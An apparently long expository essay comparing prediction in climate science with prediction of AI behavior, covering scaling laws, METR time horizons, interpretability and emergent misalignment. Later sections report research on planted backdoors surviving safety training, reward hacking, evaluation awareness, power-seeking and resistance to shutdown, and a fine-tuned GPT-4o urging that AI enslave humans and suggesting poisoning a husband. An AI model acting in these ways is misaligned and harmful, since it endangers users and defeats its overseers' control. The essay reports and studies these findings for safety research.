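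But the examples came from a model that did solve the equations, so the equations still contributed through the training data, and ACE2 presumably learned that model's cloud errors as well. Even ERA5 depends partly on a physics-based forecasting model, so none of these networks is fully independent of physics. People who want to predict AI behavior can't generate training data this way, because they have no simulator derived from established laws that could produce examples of systems nobody has built.

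A test on simulated futures also doesn't measure extrapolation if the network saw similar futures in training. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training three networks only on simulations of 1850 to 2014 and testing them on scenarios up to 2100. The most accurate network's rainfall errors rose by up to 8.44 percent. This small increase is weak evidence about how a good network would extrapolate, because all three networks were inaccurate even on the historical period, with errors of 0.8 to 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best networks.

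Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, object that uniform warming is unrealistic because the sea warms more in some places than others. They propose training a network on the cooler season and testing it on the warmer one. To check whether this works as a stand-in for climate change, they tried up to 200 small networks that predict monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, the networks that did best across seasons also tended to do best across the change from 1979–1988 to 2019–2025.

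One advantage of the seasonal test is that researchers can check the results against reconstructed real weather instead of another model's projection. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues report that leading hybrid models became significantly less accurate when the season changed. They caution that a warmer climate may be harder for any model to predict, so larger errors there don't by themselves prove that a network has failed to generalize.

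### Whether data-driven models give understanding

Scientists who understand why a model works can better judge whether it will work in a new climate. In *Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models*, Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) ask whether a model built from data can provide such understanding. They consider how accurately and how deeply the model represents a phenomenon, and how well people can grasp the model. Simple climate models are easier to grasp, while the most advanced ones represent the climate more accurately and in more depth.

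Knüsel and Baumberger reject the idea that data-driven models must be either unnecessary or inadequate for understanding. They think such a model can help if scientists can use its agreement with background knowledge to argue that it represents the phenomenon accurately, and if they can simplify it enough to grasp. Zhang and Merlis's explanation of the rainfall results partly meets the first condition, but ACE2, with 450 million weights, is far from meeting the second.

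*Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning* (Jebeile, Lam and Räz, 2020) gives five criteria for how much scientists can understand with a model. They understand more when they can anticipate how the model will respond to changes, when it captures the relevant physical processes, when its results match observations, when those results are consistent with physical knowledge, and when they know the limits within which it works. A model can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Climate scientists already use statistical methods that meet some of the criteria only partly, for instance to add local detail to global projections. Jebeile and colleagues therefore see machine learning as part of a continuum and not necessarily a radical break.

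They are right that conventional climate models also contain statistical formulas, such as the one for evaporation. By their criteria, the warming experiments also increased scientists' understanding of the networks. After changing the sea temperature, Zhang and Merlis could tell which results were physically consistent, and the patch experiments helped them locate the limits of cBottle. But they used physical theory and a physics-based model to recognize the failures. cBottle's good match to today's climate did not indicate that its energy balance would fail.

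A hybrid model allows more component-level understanding, the ability to trace a success or failure to a particular part. Chen and colleagues suggest switching off NeuralGCM's network and comparing the core alone with exact solutions or other cores, to see which errors come from which part. ACE2 has no separate core to test this way.

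## Scaling laws as candidate laws of AI performance

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate an AI system's performance to its size, training data or computing power. Engineers have used some of them to predict the results of very large training runs from much smaller ones. That looks like the kind of extrapolation climate modelers need, so scaling laws are the best candidates for laws in AI research, which has no simulator of AI behavior built on physical laws.

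### A formula for loss

A language network, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, starts by learning to predict text. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (another word for weights) and fitted their losses with

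L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size. The third comes from limited training, since the network sees only a sample of text and makes a finite number of adjustments.

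The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

A loss of 1.94 means the network typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent. Ten times as many parameters would lower the loss by about 0.045, and ten times as much text would lower it by about 0.078.

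Hoffmann and colleagues tested this example by training a network of that size, called Chinchilla, with the same computing power as an earlier network four times larger. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. It was more than four times the size of most of the largest networks in the fit, so the successful prediction was an extrapolation.

The result overturned an earlier scaling law. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found a regular relation between a network's size and its loss over many orders of magnitude. They advised anyone with ten times the computing power to make the network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should increase by a factor of about 3.2. They traced much of the difference to a setting that controls how quickly a network's adjustments shrink during training. Kaplan's group had used one schedule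 for every run, which made the results of short runs worse than they could have been. The earlier formula had fitted its data well, but it partly reflected how the group trained its networks.

### Errors in the fit

The 2022 constants were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart and fitted the same formula again:

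L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

For Chinchilla, this gives 1.97 instead of 1.94. The original program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before finding the best fit. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The faulty constants implied that training on about 70 tokens per parameter makes the best use of computing power, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, in line with two other methods in the original paper.

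The gap between the two formulas' predictions grows as they are extrapolated further beyond the data. For a network with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters, trained on 100 times as much text, the old constants give a loss of 1.75 and the corrected ones give 1.85.

A careful fit doesn't remove this problem. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as the standard method's did. It then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing in the data. The estimates of how much computing a given loss would require differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves. Some of that gap arose because the standard method didn't find the best fit. But on an artificial dataset, two sets of constants within 1 percent of the best possible fit still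 gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75.

These factors overstate the disagreement for someone who only wants to know the loss. The curves are nearly flat at that scale, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in computation. But for a company deciding how much hardware to buy, the factor of 75 is the one that matters.

### Training since 2022

Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small networks on far more text than this because small networks are cheaper to run.

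Developers also add reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the network for good results, such as a correct solution to a math problem. Hoffmann's formula doesn't cover this stage. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best network size and training settings for this stage follow power laws in computing power, but notes that there is little earlier work. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits one law to both stages. Its researchers left out each of four network sizes in turn and predicted the missing results from the other three. The largest of the four had 680 million parameters, about a hundredth of Chinchilla's size. The researchers warn that prediction errors should be at least as large for networks of 1 or 2 billion parameters as they were for the 680-million-parameter network.

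### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast from a scaling law. OpenAI fitted

L = aC^b + c,

where C is computing power, to networks that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's. It predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without looking at any partial results, and reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

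OpenAI also forecast how well networks would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval. A network's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −ln(pass rate) fell as a power law with increasing computing power. For example, if this average is 2 for a small network, corresponding to a typical pass rate of about 14 percent, and halves with every hundredfold increase in computing power, the typical pass rate rises to 37 percent after one such increase and 61 percent after two.

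OpenAI based this forecast on networks trained with at most a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, and it registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's performance matched the prediction very closely. OpenAI said its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

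These were genuine forecasts over a very large range, unlike most claims about future AI systems. But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or computing power, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise. The method also works only for problems that small networks solve at least occasionally, so it can't predict when a network will first solve a problem that every smaller one fails at. That is often what people worried about dangerous abilities most want to know.

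OpenAI reported a trend that did not continue. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a network has to judge whether a bet was wise when its outcome was misleading. Larger networks had done worse at this than smaller ones, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but GPT-4 reversed it.

### Why task scores are harder to predict than loss

Loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, while success at a task may depend on a few of them. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A network that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish 0.6 percent of its attempts. At 99 percent it will finish 37 percent of them, and at 99.9 percent about 90 percent. Steady progress on the individual steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in ability at the whole task.

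Even on a single multiple-choice question, a lower loss on the right answer doesn't guarantee that a network will choose it. Suppose a small network gives the right answer a probability of 2 percent and one wrong answer 1 percent, with the rest spread over text that isn't among the choices. A larger network gives the right answer 4 percent and the wrong one 5 percent. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it chooses the wrong one.

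In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how the scoring method affects the relationship between computing power and test performance, using five families of networks and a dozen common tests. On one set of science questions, the probability of the right answer among all possible text had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90 percent of questions. When they counted only the probability shared among the listed choices, the proportion of questions above that threshold fell to 40 percent, and scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered it further. They suggest that researchers could recover some predictability by also modeling how the probabilities of wrong answers change with scale.

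Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or had no clear trend. Small choices by the researchers also changed the results. On one question-answering test, networks trained on one collection of web text looked better than those trained on another, but the order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text. On a common-sense test, scores rose cleanly with scale in one project but not in another that set up the test differently.

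Some of this irregularity may disappear with better methods. In one case, a task seemed to have no trend only because the networks were too similar. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice, and other researchers have found clearer trends in scores averaged over dozens of tests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that loss corresponds well to capability as long as the training text stays the same, even if the network's size and design change. This regularity is much less useful for predicting the next generation of a commercial system if its developer also changes the training text.

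Individual failures can also remain hard to predict even when average performance improves. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates errors that a network repeats from errors that vary between attempts. On long artificial tasks, making the network larger reduced the repeated errors much more than the varying ones. If that holds for real work, a larger AI system would fail less often, but its remaining failures would be less consistent.

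### Scaling laws for safety-relevant behavior

Whether an AI system flatters its users or helps a criminal also depends on the training it receives after learning to predict text. Some researchers have tried to fit scaling laws to such behavior directly.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) asks how much effort it takes to bring a given fault below a fixed level as networks get larger. If the effort grows as N^α, where N is the size of the network, and α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the network. He wrote down his methods of analysis in advance, then applied them to public data on networks trained to resist attacks and to his own experiments on a family of networks with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

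| Fault to correct | Exponent α | Effort for a network ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Risky attitudes the network states | 0.48 | 3 times |
| Vulnerability to attacks | 0.60 | 4 times |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.89 | 8 times |

The 95 percent interval for attacks was 0.42 to 0.78, and Canale counts the result for sycophancy as undetermined. He also planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. Retraining removed it quickly when the trigger was known, but ordinary safety training left it in place at four of the five sizes, so no single exponent describes how hard it is to remove.

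Canale explains why such fits may be too optimistic. Suppose the true effort is N^0.5 + 0.001 N^1.5, with N in units of the smallest network. Between sizes 1 and 100, effort grows about elevenfold, and a power law fitted to those two sizes predicts about 120 at size 10,000. The prediction falls far below the true value of 1,100 because the second term was too small to notice in the early data. In his own experiments, the exponents for false answers and risky attitudes rose toward 1 among the largest networks. He makes no claim about today's leading AI systems.

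The most accurate forecasts predict how well probes work. A probe is a simple program that checks a network's internal activity for signs of something, such as a harmful request. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits laws to the smaller networks in a family and predicts how well probes will work on the next size up. The predicted error rate was within 0.02 of the real one in 72 percent of cases and within 0.05 in 97 percent. A straight line through the two largest networks in the fit came within 0.02 in only 54 percent. This is a proper test because the researchers left the results being predicted out of the fit. However, the forecasts extend only one size beyond the data, and they predict how well people can monitor a network, not what the network will do.

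*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to examine whether 15 models, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, internally distinguish a test from real use. The probes separated the two better in larger models, and the paper fits a power law to this trend that it says allows people to forecast deceptive behavior. That claim goes beyond the measurements, because a model may contain information about whether it is in a test without acting on it.

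Effects can even change direction with size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies training that rewards a network for giving consistent answers. Some of the networks had a deliberate fault called reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In networks of 7 to 20 billion parameters, the training reduced the fault in 58 percent of runs. At 70 billion, where there were only about ten runs per fault, it reduced the fault in none, and on average the fault got worse. A developer who had relied on the smaller networks would have expected the training to reduce it.

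General ability doesn't predict safety very well either. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems will use dangerous tools, the correlation between a system's safety score and its general quality was only about 0.10.

Other researchers hold the network fixed and extrapolate over the number of times people use it. A developer might test a few thousand requests before releasing a system that will receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test request will draw out a harmful response. The highest probability in a sample usually rises as the sample grows, so the researchers plot that rise and extend the line to larger samples. This assumes that future requests will resemble past ones.

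*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) severely tests this kind of forecast, using only 44 requests for each fit. For each of the eleven networks tested, the forecast was too low at some scale of use. At its worst scale, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 for a network with 1 billion parameters and by a factor of 246 for one with 27 billion. Larger networks were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

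### METR's time horizons

The most widely quoted trend in AI tracks performance by release date instead of computing power. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR estimates this horizon by fitting a curve to each system's successes and failures, then plots the horizons against release dates.

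In January 2026, METR (2026) published a table in which the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Starting from 5 hours, the horizon would reach 66 hours (less than two weeks of full-time work) after two years at the slower rate and about 1,470 hours (about nine months) at the faster one. Researchers cannot tell from the data which rate will continue, because no theory explains why the horizon should double at a fixed rate at all.

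The rate also depends on which tasks are used. METR's January table used a larger set of tasks than before. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days. Switching to the larger set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for the much newer GPT-5 by 55 percent, though none of these systems had changed.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that multiplying human time by a given factor always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that this was roughly true except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks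 to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Progress may have looked faster in some years partly because systems were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

By 2026, the newest systems had reached the limit of what METR could reliably measure with its existing tasks, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave as 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of these, AI systems had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Progress on tasks that a computer can check is therefore uncertain evidence of progress on other work.

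In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the trend already overstates what AI can do in practice. He cites data from OpenAI and Google about their own research work. Between June and October, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This record covers only four months at one company, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, another leading developer.

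However, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's systems had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI's help with the research. If METR is right, neither a steady trend over time nor a formula based only on computing power would have predicted the speedup.

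### Deriving scaling laws from theory

A trend or a fitted formula would deserve more trust if somebody could explain it. Hoffmann and colleagues had some theory to start from, since results for simpler networks and training methods suggested exponents of about 1/2 for both model size and data. But they measured 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two situations. In the first, a developer keeps adding data to a network of fixed size, or keeps enlarging a network with fixed data. The loss approaches a limit, and the way it does so follows simply from the limit being well behaved. In the second, one resource is practically unlimited and the other constrains performance. The paper explains this case by treating the data as points on a smooth surface, which a larger network can represent in finer detail.

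The number of dimensions of the surface then determines how fast the loss falls. With 100 times as many points, neighboring points are 10 times closer together on a flat sheet but only about a fifth closer in 20 dimensions, so the same increase in size lowers the loss much less. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan estimated the number of dimensions for some small datasets and found that this number predicted the exponent for network size. However, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three competing explanations and describes the causes as poorly understood.

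Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) come closest to physics so far in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They start with two properties of text that can be defined without reference to a scaling law: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get farther apart, and how much easier the next token is to predict with more of the preceding text. Distant words carry useful information, but the correlations are faint, so a network needs more data to detect them. From these two properties, the researchers calculate the scaling exponent for data with no adjustable constants. The result closely matched measurements on two quite different collections of text.

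This approach resembles how scientists calculate carbon dioxide's forcing from spectral lines measured in the laboratory. So far it covers only cases where data is the limiting resource, and the researchers tested it on older network designs. Other theorists disagree about where the exponents come from. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives them from the fact that a few patterns in data are common and most are rare, and suggests that developers could improve the exponents by selecting their data differently. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that general mechanisms fix the exponents and that data mostly affects constants such as A and B.

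Experiments can help decide between these views. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained networks on random paths through artificial graphs. Scaling laws appeared even when the data had no power-law correlations, so scaling laws don't require them. But when they trained networks on simpler and simpler imitations of English, the exponents changed steadily. This is evidence against the view that data never affects the exponents, at least for text much simpler than real language.

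### Comparison with physics

A scaling law is less secure than conservation of energy, but so are most formulas in a climate model. A fairer comparison is with the formula for carbon dioxide forcing, 5.35 ln(C/C₀), which is a simple curve with a fitted constant.

The two differ most in their independent support. The constant 5.35 rests on laboratory physics, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their constants to losses from the same kind of network whose loss they wanted to predict. If Cagnetta and colleagues' theory holds for large modern networks, it would give scaling laws for loss more independent support. None of these theories derives a task score, a tendency to deceive or a time horizon.

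Scientists also know why the forcing formula holds over a roughly thousandfold range of concentrations and not beyond it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that scaling laws have held over a wider range, six orders of magnitude of network size, but calls them empirical regularities that may break down at larger scales. Engineers know some of the conditions under which the laws hold. Hoffmann and colleagues expect their results to hold for different collections of text only if the network reads each text no more than once. But nobody can calculate in advance the size at which the formula will fail. The report also notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with scaling laws, so a formula for loss can hold without predicting whether a system is worth running.

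Conserved quantities are the hardest part of physics to replace. Conservation of energy limits how far a badly tuned cloud formula can distort the warming a climate model predicts. The one comparable rule for language networks is that the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. This rule implies that no network's average loss can fall below the true unpredictability of the text, which E represents.

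But this rule constrains behavior about as weakly as conservation of water constrains regional rainfall. If training makes one harmful answer less likely, some other answer must become more likely, but the rule doesn't determine whether that is a refusal or a different harmful answer.

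## Explaining AI behavior from training and internal mechanisms

Scaling laws summarize how networks have performed without explaining why. To explain a network's behavior, researchers can start from its equations, which they know exactly, whereas climate scientists' programs only approximate the atmosphere. But AI researchers have no law that connects a network's equations to the behavior people care about, such as whether a chatbot will lie.

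### Exact equations and the missing law

A network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by its weights and passes the results through simple functions, layer after layer. Training changes the weights by a rule whose basic form is

θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. ∇L is the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Take a network with a single weight, w, that multiplies its input. It should turn 2 into 6, but w starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. At that point the error falls at a rate of 16 per unit of w. With η at 0.05, the rule raises w by 0.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the error drops to 5.76. Engineers train a chatbot by repeating this kind of step with billions of weights.

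Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and every intermediate number. Since nothing about the process is hidden, the obstacle to a theory is, in their view, complexity. Anyone with a network's weights can run it to see how it responds to a given prompt. But each run shows the response to only one prompt, and this method can't show how a network will respond before it has been trained.

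Climate modelers face a similar gap between their equations and the averages over a grid box, but conservation laws still constrain those averages because the energy in a box is the sum of the energy in its parts. A chatbot's honesty is not a sum of contributions from its weights, and nobody knows of another quantity whose sum over the weights limits how often the chatbot lies.

Training conserves some quantities. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a, then by a weight b. If the training steps are very small, a changes at a rate of −bg and b at a rate of −ag, where g measures how the loss depends on the product ab. Both a² and b² then change at a rate of −2abg, so a² − b² stays constant. If a starts at 2 and b at 1, the difference stays at 3. If fitting the data requires ab to be 6, training ends with a at about 2.77 and b at about 2.16.

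This law determines how the product ab is split between the two weights, but it lets ab take any value, and the network's behavior depends only on ab. Simon and colleagues explain that such laws come from symmetries, meaning changes to the weights that leave the output the same, and that more realistic networks have them too. Conservation of energy is useful to climate scientists because a planet's temperature depends on its energy, whereas the conserved quantity in this example doesn't affect the network's behavior.

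### Theories of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training is emerging and propose to call it learning mechanics. Like much of physics, it would describe averages and other large-scale statistics instead of following each of a network's weights.

One success of deep learning theory is explaining how the learning rate, η, limits sharpness during training. Near its lowest point, the loss is shaped like a bowl, ½sw², where w is the distance from that point and s is the sharpness of the curve. Each training step multiplies w by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.1, w halves in size at every step when s is 15, but grows by half when s is 25. The boundary is at s = 2/η, or 20 in this case, and is much like the limit on a climate model's time step. When researchers train a network on all its data at once, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists have explained why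 it stops rising, and their equations closely match the measured path of the weights. They still have no quantitative explanation, for realistic networks, of why the sharpness rises in the first place.

Theory has also helped engineers choose learning rates for large networks. They want to find the best rate on a small network, which takes less compute to train, and then use it on a large one. With ordinary settings this fails, because the best rate falls as networks get wider. Theorists used the mathematics of infinitely wide networks to work out how to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly the same. This extrapolation from theory works on real networks, although theorists can't fully explain why it works so well at widths far below what the theory assumes.

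These results predict how training will proceed, but not what a network will say to a user. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. To use it to predict lying, someone would first have to identify lying with something measurable inside the network. Simon and colleagues hope that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for the parts of a trained network that produce its behavior, will supply that connection.

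### Testing a mechanism by changing it

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied several of Anthropic's Claude systems. Each layer of a network passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated which change in the activations would make the network more likely to produce that token, immediately or later, on average over 1,000 texts. They could then list the words that a layer represented most strongly, including words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

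One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The middle layers represented "spider", which suggests that the network first identified the animal and then its number of legs. To test this, the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component and changed nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in the smallest system and 70 percent in two larger ones.

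Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, so the network seems to have used the animal before it had the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" component contained a trace of the answer "8", in which case the swap would prove little about intermediate steps.

Another experiment shows why researchers need to intervene as well as observe. Given a passage in Spanish, the network represented the word "Spanish" whether it had to name a famous author who wrote in that language or continue the text. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the network named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Someone who had only read the activations would probably have concluded that the same component controlled both tasks.

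Gurnee and colleagues also tested a new prediction from their account. If a network reasons with representations of what it might say, then training it to state ethical principles when interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. After this training, behavior improved in the uninterrupted cases, and removing the newly trained representations largely reversed the improvement. Climate scientists used a similar method when they replaced simulated clouds with observed ones to find the cause of an error. Results like these are better evidence for a mechanism than an explanation fitted to known behavior.

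The method has large gaps. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the components it finds never account for more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations. An auditor who sees no suspicious words therefore can't rule out that the network is doing something suspicious.

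Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that years of this research had given no insight into AI behavior and that its basic assumption was flawed. The later swaps are a reasonable reply for short tasks with a known intermediate step. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open network, so the method is not limited to Anthropic's systems. But nobody has used such mechanisms to predict how a network will behave over weeks of independent work, and researchers have to check each new network because no law guarantees that it will contain the same parts.

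### Theorems about ideal agents

Researchers can also ignore the network and ask what any sufficiently capable agent would do. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) contains the best-known result of this kind. It assumes a world with a finite number of states and known rules for moving between them. The agent receives a reward that depends on the state it is in, and it always acts to get the most reward possible.

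Suppose such an agent cares only about its final state. It can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or enter a hall with three doors, each leading to a different final state. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 different orders. Being switched off has the highest reward in only 6 of them, so in the other 18 the agent should enter the hall. Any four different numbers would give the same result.

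The theorem generalizes this example. If the outcomes available through one action include a copy of all those available through another, then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second across all possible ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. The paper defines a state's power as, roughly, the best reward an agent could obtain from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2 and the hall has a power of 3/4.

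The result depends on how the states are connected and isn't true by definition, because seeking power can be a detour. In the paper's counterexample, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is less likely to be optimal.

Turner and colleagues proved this without any data from AI systems, so in that respect their theorem is the closest thing in this field to first principles. It faces the same difficulty as the four-step argument about climate models, where true laws are useful only if the program approximates them closely enough. No real AI system acts optimally. Turner's later work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the analysis to agents that fall short of the best possible reward by a limited amount. But to apply that to a chatbot, someone would have to know which reward it is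 pursuing, and it may not be pursuing any. Developers use rewards to adjust a network's weights, and this can produce habits that earned reward in training without giving the network a goal of obtaining it.

The shuffling also gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, whereas developers train toward particular behavior. If they trained a system that prefers to be switched off on request, it would be one of the 6 cases in 24. The theorem is a good reason to worry about goals nobody has chosen carefully, but it doesn't give the probability that a trained system will resist being switched off.

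### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI reported an unexpected change in an AI system's behavior. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the system behind most versions of ChatGPT, by training it further on a small, specialized set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by code with an unlabeled security flaw.

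GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, as intended, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. It gave such answers 20 percent of the time on a selected group of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger group, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A smaller system, GPT-4o mini, did not show it unless they specifically asked for code.

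Betley called it a "totally accidental finding". The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising possible results would be, and they rated the actual results as highly surprising. This survey is better evidence than the team's own surprise, because people who already know a result tend to find it obvious.

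In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair. They used a second network to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, then strengthened, one at a time, the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. Ten had strong effects on misalignment, and the strongest represented what they called a toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues suggest that a network learns many characters from its original training text and that the bad examples strengthen the nasty ones. Further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment produced by insecure code.

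In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other networks. Strengthening one feature made a well-behaved network give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They traced the features to web pages about villains and domination, which supports the idea that the characters come from the original training text.

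Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Using the network from before fine-tuning, they compared its activations for 822 test prompts with its average activations for the fine-tuning examples. The closer a prompt was to the examples, the more malicious its answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of network and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterward.

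Li and colleagues also found that changing the form of the examples, from advice to code or from code to advice, while keeping the content the same lowered the rate of misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. They then took the direction in the activations associated with misalignment in a network trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment increased, whereas it should have decreased if a single evil persona caused every case. This is strong evidence against one universal mechanism, but particular personas could still contribute to particular cases.

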